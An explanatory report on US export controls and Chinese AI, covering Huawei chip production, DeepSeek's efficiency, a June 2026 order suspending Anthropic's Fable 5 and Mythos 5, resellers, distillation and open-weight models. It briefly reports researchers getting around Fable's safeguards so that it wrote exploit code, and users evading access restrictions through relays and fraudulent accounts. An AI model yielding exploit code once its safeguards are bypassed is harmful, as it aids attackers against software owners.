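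Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, and its next will link 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. In the larger system, distant chips share connections, so programmers have to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei also lacks the chips to build many such systems. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

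### Machines, yields and memory

Huawei designs its chips but relies mainly on SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer, to make them. SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC would have received its first in 2019 if the United States had not persuaded the Dutch government to stop the sale, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). It instead prints each layer in several passes on older machines, which is slower and causes more errors. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead until at least 2030.

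Errors matter more on large chips, because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall at random, the yield, or the share of chips that work, is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would have a yield of 12 percent. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At that defect rate, the yield would be 18 percent for each of the larger pieces and 35 percent for each of the smaller ones. Huawei probably accepted less powerful chips so that it could make more of them.

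Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. South Korean companies make most of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks in the months before. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that memory limits Huawei more than processors do.

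Epoch AI estimates where Huawei will get the memory for the 1.5 million chips it is likely to make in 2026:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the total and more than 40 percent of the computing power. Many of the 910C's processors also came from TSMC, which made them for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei. Some of the apparent substitution is therefore diversion of components. Thales's "ITAR-free" satellites similarly contained American parts.

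Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The US Commerce Secretary said in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls, McGuire called 400,000 the high end of public estimates and tested 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. IDC later counted about 812,000. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Patel and colleagues' article, had expected the memory stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it lasted into 2026.

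McGuire's forecast was low, but his main conclusion still holds, because even 800,000 chips gave Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing output. Epoch AI puts the figure for 2026 below 4 percent. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

### Controls on machines and controls on chips

Most of these limits come from controls on machines and components, whereas the controls on finished chips bring Chinese manufacturers more customers. In 2026, limited supply seems to matter more than extra demand. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, but that Chinese factories can barely keep up with its orders. While the factories are full, another ban on Nvidia chips would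 bring Huawei more customers, but Huawei could supply few extra chips that year. The ban would mainly let Huawei charge more, and the added revenue could pay for expansion.

Taken together, the American controls may have made China's chip industry smaller than it would otherwise have been. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines and government money, SMIC would probably have overtaken Samsung and Intel to become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. If so, Chinese chips do not offset the controls at all, because the controls have reduced the number of chips China makes. This scenario is plausible but far from certain, since Samsung and Intel have EUV machines and have still struggled to win AI chip orders away from TSMC.

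AI Frontiers also says that controls on chipmaking machines kept Chinese companies interested in American chips by preventing Huawei from making enough of its own. A government that wanted China to remain dependent would therefore restrict the machines and sell the chips. The United States has moved somewhat closer to that policy since it allowed H200 sales to China.

The machine controls have also redirected Chinese engineering. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. The controls don't cover many of the tools this requires. At Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip is 54 percent denser and uses 41 percent less power. But phone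 chips are smaller and run cooler than AI chips, and Huawei does not plan a folded AI chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to sell chips with stacked circuits in 2028, made with a much finer process.

### Beijing's restrictions and the H200

Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 percent in the first half of 2026, and American rules cannot fully explain the drop. For much of that period the rules were looser than a year earlier, since the United States had banned the H20 in April 2025 and began to license the far more powerful H200 in January 2026. Stockpiling before the H20 ban may have inflated the year-earlier figure, and American conditions on the H200 may have slowed sales. But the Chinese government also limited purchases. It required its own approval for Nvidia imports that American rules allowed, and it pushed agencies and companies to buy domestic chips, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers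 claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports.

McGuire, an American analyst, called the Chinese government's earlier reluctance to accept H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, arguing that a country so short of computing power would not refuse any. SemiAnalysis, also American, suspected the same. The United States then offered the H200, but the Chinese government was still restricting imports in November 2026. It may have been holding out for Nvidia's newest chips. It now looks at least as likely that the government decided to accept a worse shortage for a few years so that Huawei would have customers.

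The H200 also partly tests the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. Huang has long said that the controls help Huawei take the market. If access to Nvidia's chips were enough to prevent this, Chinese buyers should have returned in 2026 and Huawei's growth should have slowed. Instead, Huawei nearly doubled its shipments in the first half of the year. It was also expanding in 2024, when Chinese companies could freely buy H20s and bought them in very large numbers.

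But China has probably received too few H200s for a fair test. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million in 2026, which would provide more than three times the computing power of all the chips Huawei will produce this year. Even if every Nvidia chip that IDC counted was an H200, Nvidia was selling them at less than half that rate. Reopening sales after three years of bans also doesn't show what would have happened without the bans.

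Chinese companies still seem to want Nvidia's chips as much as before. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that black-market prices for racks of B300s had reached $2.8 million in November. Individual buyers still depended on American hardware, but their government could keep them from buying it. Keeping China dependent by selling it chips therefore requires the Chinese government's cooperation, which the United States mostly did not get in 2026.

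### What DeepSeek saved

Better methods can also take the place of chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, in late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s, roughly eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. V3 matched or beat that model on many tests. The $5.6 million excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, so a newcomer would have to spend far more to build such a model.

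Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Google researchers had published large models of this kind by 2021, before the AI chip controls, so scarcity did not cause the invention, though it gave DeepSeek a strong reason to refine it. The effect of the controls is much clearer in the low-level code that DeepSeek's engineers wrote to make up for the H800's slow links, a result of the 2022 rule. The code kept the chips calculating while data travelled between them.

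DeepSeek's workaround for slow connections made up for some of what the rule had taken away. It is less useful to an American laboratory whose chips have fast connections, so it narrowed the gap between them a little. Mixture of experts, by contrast, is a published method that also helps laboratories with more chips. Epoch AI says that methods that need less memory would likewise help Nvidia as well as Huawei, because both are short of it.

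Efficiency still matters to a government that worries about what a rival can do rather than how far behind it is. If a model needs a certain amount of computing power to help design a weapon, an elevenfold reduction in that amount lets many more laboratories gain that ability, even if the leaders stay just as far ahead.

DeepSeek was still short of chips. After releasing R1 in January 2025, it had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. In December 2025 it again named computing power as its main constraint, according to McGuire. Media reports cited by AI Frontiers suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle in 2025, often in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. Some of those companies may have bought chips because the controls had made chips a political priority, although AI Frontiers calls the evidence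 for this weak. If so many chips really were idle, poor use of chips caused part of China's shortage.

### A larger industry with less computing power

Controls can strengthen Huawei and still leave China with much less computing power. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. If Chinese customers had bought 20 percent of its 2026 output, they would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000. If its share of Chinese production is the same as in ChinaTalk's count, all Chinese chipmakers together will produce about 1.1 million.

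| Share of Nvidia's 2026 output that China would have bought | Offset if the chip controls induced all Chinese production | Offset if they induced half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 25% |
| 20% | 25% | 12% |

These figures cover only the chip controls and treat the limits on machines and memory as fixed. They also leave out the chips that Nvidia still sells in China and the H200s that the Chinese government keeps out. Both reduce the amount that American rules deny China, so the true offset is higher. If the two together came to 1 million H100-equivalents, the 25 percent in the bottom row would rise to about 32 percent. Even so, Chinese production seems to replace well under half of what the chip controls deny, unless China would have bought far less from Nvidia than it once did.

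The case for a larger effect depends mainly on what happens in later years. The controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI thinks feedback from Chinese laboratories could considerably improve Huawei's software, though it is still years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but only 12 to 18 percent of what it may make in 2028.

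Chinese chips have hardly begun to compete outside China. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese suppliers to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, but to have only about 13 percent of the world market. As of mid-2025, AI Frontiers had found only one announced deal to sell Huawei AI chips abroad, for 3,000 in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government had retracted it. Huawei has little reason to look for foreign customers while it cannot fill its orders at home. If memory production grows as planned, that could change before 2030.

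## The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Chip controls take years to work, and many other changes obscure their effects, but the American order of 12 June 2026 took effect within hours. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone and restored the public one nineteen days later. Both changes were abrupt and outside users' control, so researchers could observe what people did when a leading model disappeared. Most of the work that one researcher could trace moved to an older Anthropic model. A Chinese competitor also grew fast that month, but it had just released a better model, which probably explains most of its growth.

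### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic limited Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company disabled both models that evening and kept its other models running. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who call the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model.

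The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same problems and found that they could do as much. If so, foreign availability was high for this ability, and withholding Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It does not make the same argument about Mythos, which it describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

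The exemptions of 26 June covered only Mythos, and let certain American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls this a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Fable was less attractive after the suspension than before it. A new filter blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, most subscribers could spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable. After that, they had to buy credits to use it.

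### What programmers did without Fable

The most detailed evidence comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Hua, a researcher at Harvard, used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. To change a project there, a programmer opens a pull request, and someone with the right permissions merges it into the project or rejects it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model used.

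Hua found 297 developers who named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during its first three days. Over those three days, 82.3 percent of their Claude-labelled pull requests named Fable. During the suspension, 0.9 percent named Fable and 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable returned, only 26.9 percent named it.

Those shares are simple counts. Hua also used a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether developers finished less work without Fable. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Hua compared the suspension with the periods before and after it, when Fable was available, adjusting for each developer's usual merge rate and any daily changes common to both groups. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to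 4.3.

The affected developers did not slow down either. Each opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. By these measures, the order disrupted their work so little that there was hardly any loss to offset.

That is surprising, because Fable had scored 80.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, against 69.2 percent for Opus 4.8. Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving AI tasks that the weaker model can already do. Five ordinary upgrades in 2026 fit this explanation. When 1,208 developers moved to a newer Claude model by choice, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2).

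But a merge is a crude measure of success. The affected developers were already getting more than 90 percent of their pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could raise that rate only slightly. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged their own work 95 percent of the time, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but not whether the code was good or how long it took to write. Developers may also have put off their hardest tasks until Fable came back.

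The results apply to everyday programming, whereas the government was worried about cyberattacks. An organisation that used Mythos to find weaknesses in its own software had no obvious replacement, and Hua's data do not cover such users.

### Developers who may have left

Hua's sample could also miss developers who left Claude for OpenAI or a Chinese model, because the 74.6 percent is a share of pull requests with a Claude label. Suppose 100 developers each open one labelled pull request a day. After the order, 40 switch to another company, 45 to Opus 4.8 and 15 to other Claude models. Opus 4.8 then accounts for 45 of the 60 remaining labelled pull requests, or 75 percent. The figure would be the same if nobody had left and 75 of the 100 had chosen Opus 4.8.

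To check for this, Hua collected all the pull requests these developers opened, with or without a label. During the suspension, 253 of the developers were active, but only 84 opened any pull requests with a Claude label. The share of the developers' pull requests with a label fell from 16.5 percent in Fable's first three days to 6.7 percent during the suspension.

The share had also been 6.7 percent before Fable came out, so the drop is weak evidence that many developers left Claude. Hua had selected developers who used Fable, with a label, in those three days, so the share was bound to be unusually high then. The missing labels are also weak evidence that anyone left. In a check of 1,219 merged pull requests that developers had made with Claude, only about 1 percent named the model in the description. The 169 active developers without labels may have switched to a competitor, or they may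 have kept using Claude without saying so. The data suggest that labelled use of Claude went back to normal, but they cannot rule out a sizeable loss to other companies.

Fable's low share after its return does not prove that developers decided not to rely on it again, though some may have. One developer used a custom label that did not name a model, and those pull requests made up about 28 percent of the group's Claude-labelled total in July. Without them, Fable's share would have been about 37 percent instead of 26.9. The usage limit, the stricter filter, the extra charge and the 4 July holiday also gave people reasons to use Fable less, and Anthropic had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

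### Who gained traffic

OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Switching is easy there, so its traffic should reveal some of the departures that GitHub labels hide. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article that uses OpenRouter's daily data, gives each company's weekly share of prompt tokens (the fragments of words that users send to a model):

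| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The article concludes that Z.ai, the Beijing laboratory formerly called Zhipu, took most of the 3.1 percentage points of share that Anthropic lost after its peak. That is possible, but the figures support it only weakly. MiniMax, another Chinese company, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, although no government had suspended its models. Anthropic's peak also came in the week of Fable's launch. Compared with the week before the launch, its share fell by only 1.5 points. Total traffic grew over the same period from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week, so Anthropic's own traffic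 rose from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion.

The zeros for Z.ai are also wrong. Its older model, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or between 1.5 and 2 percent of the total. The article's full table seems to leave out less popular models. Z.ai's real gain was probably between five and six percentage points.

Most of that gain came with a new model, GLM-5.2. On the three days after the order, a weekend and a Monday, GLM-5.1 handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual level. Traffic to Z.ai's models rose about fivefold on Tuesday 16 June, when the company opened GLM-5.2 to outside developers. If the order alone had sent Fable's users to Z.ai, some should have arrived by Monday. But they may have been waiting for a better model than GLM-5.1, so the order could still have made the launch more successful.

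Z.ai tried to benefit from the order. It began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, one day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The company's announcement, *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, set the release for 5:21, apparently a reference to the minute when Anthropic received the letter. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, but it may have moved the launch date, and the suspension gave it a lot of free publicity.

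GLM-5.2 would probably have done well even without the order. It cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, and anyone could download its weights. Cheap Chinese models had been gaining traffic on OpenRouter for more than a year, and by April 2026 Chinese open-weight laboratories had more than half of the traffic that Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) tracked. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenRouter's own records, found that capable new open-weight models often won substantial traffic within weeks of release.

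Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, some customers displaced by the control on models went to a company that was already working without American chips.

OpenRouter warns in its *AI Model Rankings* that its figures do not represent the whole market. They leave out everyone who buys directly from a model's developer, and they measure tokens, not users or spending.

A second marketplace, Vercel, does publish spending figures. According to its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic received 61 percent of spending in June, down from 65 percent in May but in line with April. Total spending grew by 27 percent, so spending on Anthropic's models still rose by about 19 percent. Daily traffic to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 grew about fiftyfold in two weeks, yet open-weight models together received less than 4 percent of spending. OpenAI's share rose from 13.3 to 16.1 percent,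 so if any company picked up sales that Anthropic lost on Vercel, it was more likely OpenAI than Z.ai. However, the spending figures are monthly totals at list prices and include the eleven days before the order.

### Hedging by governments and companies

Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported public alarm among allied leaders in Europe and Canada within five days of the order. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

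Such warnings are easy to issue. A government that meant to reduce its dependence would have to cancel contracts, change its purchasing rules or pay for a replacement, and these steps would count as a response to the order only if the order, rather than earlier plans, had prompted them. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski were still proposing such measures to governments. Slow progress in the first few months would not mean that the warnings were empty, since Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, took 17 years from proposal to service.

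Companies could act sooner. Two coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, added GLM-5.2 on the day of its release. Vercel found that the number of customers using GLM-5.2 grew much faster than the number of tokens they sent to it. This is consistent with companies testing the model or setting it up as a backup while keeping most of their work elsewhere. But companies usually try any cheap new model this way, so the order may not have been the reason.

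Switching saved less than the price suggested, at least for OpenAI customers. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so a customer would pay for more than two and a half times as many tokens.

A Chinese model is also an uncertain hedge. Forkast relays a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss barring foreigners from the country's best models. Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, but a company that relies on GLM-5.2 would presumably want later versions of the model.

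The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that until Congress acts, American developers must expect that the government can suspend their main products with little warning. Anthropic responded to this risk by promising officials early access to its most powerful new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a failure of safeguards is. One proposed criterion is how much the failure adds to what existing tools can do, which is close to a test of foreign availability. Most of these measures were still promises when Anthropic announced them on 30 June. Other leading developers had reportedly gone further and let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

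### How far nineteen days can take the evidence

The suspension is good evidence of how easily people can switch models in the short run. Hua's developers stopped using Fable within a day, and their output did not noticeably fall. But they had an unusually easy substitute, because the order left Opus 4.8 available in the same tool from the same company. The H20, a weaker American chip, similarly kept some customers in China with Nvidia while it was legal. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have forced people to choose another company, and the results might have been very different.

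The episode is much weaker evidence about lasting change. Few companies can have come to depend on Fable, which had been on sale for three days. Anthropic said from the start that it was working to restore access, which gave customers a reason to wait. Nineteen days is also too short for most large organisations to change suppliers, even if they decide to on the first day.

Later market data cannot settle whether the suspension pushed users to substitutes. In the week beginning 2 November, Z.ai had 7.4 percent of requests on OpenRouter and Anthropic had 5.8 percent, according to a copy of the rankings page, *AI Model Rankings*. These shares of requests are not directly comparable with June's shares of tokens. Z.ai's requests had also fallen by 38 percent in a single week, with no order to explain the drop. By November, both companies and most of their competitors had released newer models.

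The order required Anthropic to cut off only foreign users, but it was unable to do so, and everyone lost Fable together. The blanket shutdown also prevented the most useful comparison, between foreign users who lost access and Americans who kept it. The switching data therefore do not show whether foreign customers became warier than American ones. Anthropic's contract renewals might show this, if foreign customers who had bought its models before June left at a higher rate over the following year than similar American customers.

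## Resold access, copied models and open weights

The June order took Fable away for nineteen days, but people in China have never had authorised access to Claude or ChatGPT. In September 2025, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Anthropic also barred companies whose majority owners are from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. These limits are company policy rather than export controls, though Anthropic cites national security. People who want the same abilities can still buy access from a reseller, train another model on Claude's answers, or download an open-weight rival.

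### Access through resellers

Resellers hold accounts abroad and sell customers in China access to them. The trade is fairly open. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were in this business, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise on ordinary shopping sites.

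The largest count comes from Team Cymru, a security firm that scans the internet. It looked for relays, which are servers that pass customers' requests on to a model's developer, so that the developer sees only the relay. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days and later more than 80,000. Some of that increase may come from longer searching. The number of relays is also a poor guide to the number of users, since a relay may serve a few friends or thousands of customers.

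Team Cymru also measured traffic through 304 of the relays. In eight days, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent them about 14 terabytes of data, or about 3.5 gigabytes per address. That is too much to be typed text, but coding tools could produce it because they resend long files with every request. Nobody has published an estimate of the share of Claude's use that passes through resellers, so there is no way to calculate how much of the ban's effect they offset.

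Prices suggest that the ban is only one reason for the trade. Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, as theory predicts, but resold Claude can cost as little as 10 percent of the official price, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Team Cymru's researchers think that some sellers exploit promotional offers and may use stolen credentials, which would explain the low prices. Some customers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a paper on unofficial resellers, examines their deceptive claims and attributes the market to high official prices as well as regional limits. A student who pays a tenth of the official price might not pay full price even if Anthropic allowed it.

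Stricter enforcement seems to have helped resellers. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account if they hide their location, but Anthropic more often suspends accounts it suspects are Chinese, which has fuelled an underground trade in Claude. Claude's popularity with programmers could also be part of the reason. A US House committee report, as summarised by ASIS, an association of security professionals, found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through intermediaries after American labs tightened their rules.

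The effect of the ban on Chinese-owned companies is harder to judge, because no one has published figures from before and after it. The ban probably deterred established companies more than individuals, because a large company needs contracts and reliable service and has good reason not to send its code through a stranger's server. ChinaTalk reports that resellers may now trade records of customers' requests.

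### How distillation works and what laboratories allege

In distillation, a developer asks one model, the teacher, questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. At each word of an answer, the student assigns a probability to the word the teacher chose. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the penalty falls from 2.3 to 0.7. After many thousands of examples, the student starts to handle similar tasks the way the teacher does.

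Developers often distill their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions (CNAS, 2026). A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible word. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher chose, so its student learns less from each answer.

American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the company made a larger accusation against Alibaba in June, involving almost 25,000 accounts over six weeks.

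| Laboratory | Accusation | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million |

OpenAI has also said that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect its models' answers and found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused the four laboratories in the table, plus StepFun and Z.ai, of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought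 the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In September, none of the six companies answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the agencies' claims a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry had already denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, but said distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

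Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic says, for example, that details of some accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but this relies on Anthropic's own records. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received from it, and could not tell whether this was distillation. Ordinary coding work seems at least as likely, since a distiller mainly wants long answers, which would increase the data received.

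### How much ability distillation transfers

Even if all the accusations are true, they do not show how much Claude's answers improved the Chinese models. Alibaba would have collected about 58 billion tokens, assuming 2,000 per exchange, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 250 times as many. Claude's answers could still matter much more than their volume suggests, because a model learns most of its general knowledge from a huge initial body of text, and developers then use far smaller sets of good examples to teach it to reason or write software.

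The February figures suggest that the reported number of exchanges is a poor guide to a model's quality. MiniMax allegedly had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet both had models in the top 15 of a leading performance ranking. Either the number of exchanges has little influence on quality, or Anthropic missed most of what DeepSeek did.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, its new open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Fable had been available to the public for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to collect useful answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax once redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But Moonshot must have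 done most of K3's training before it could have used Fable, so copying from Fable could have improved only the last stages. Older Claude and GPT models may have contributed more.

A laboratory could settle this by training the same model twice, once with the teacher model's answers and once without, and comparing the results on new tasks. None of the accused or accusing companies has published such an experiment. Kratsios said that distilled models seem to perform comparably on "select benchmarks", which would be consistent with the models having copied some skills well and others poorly.

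Anthropic argues that people are wrong to treat China's progress as evidence against chip controls, because much of that progress depends on American models and large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is partly sound. The American company's computers produce the answers used to train the copy, so distillation is a little like renting its chips. A laboratory that relied mainly on copying would also tend to trail the models it copied, and Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. But a laboratory working independently with fewer chips could trail by the same amount.

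The controls are also not the only reason laboratories distil models, because distillation saves money even for a laboratory with plenty of chips. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that American export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation.

### Tokens and company budgets

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so users don't need a reseller. Chinese models went from almost none of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, to most of it within eighteen months, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC. That puts the start around late 2024. In mid-July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*), and in early November Z.ai was still receiving more requests there than Anthropic.

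*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens. Its customers are unusually ready to switch, since 70 percent of accounts use models from at least two providers. Borri and colleagues warn that the data probably overrepresent developers and sophisticated users.

Business spending has changed much less. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks which AI services its customers pay for. Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent in January 2026 to 6.1 percent in July (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Anthropic's share in July was 43.5 percent and OpenAI's was 39.7 percent, and both were still growing. Ramp's economist found that the growth of open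 models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

Price accounts for much of the difference between the two sources. DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87 per million output tokens and Fable costs $50, according to Fortune (2026). A company that generates 90 million output tokens with DeepSeek V4 and 10 million with Fable gets 90 percent of its tokens from DeepSeek but spends only 14 percent of its money there ($78 of $578).

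Ramp's figure also has flaws. It counts a business that spends $50 a month the same as one that spends $500,000, and the platforms also carry American open models. But it misses companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines and companies that use one inside another company's product. Cursor, an AI coding company, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, so a business that pays for Cursor may use a Chinese model without its accounts showing it.

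### Why customers choose open models

Companies that have switched mostly cite cost. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models, according to Fortune (2026). Buyers are also economising among American models. Fable accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, which suggests that they would have looked for something cheaper than the best American model whatever the government did.

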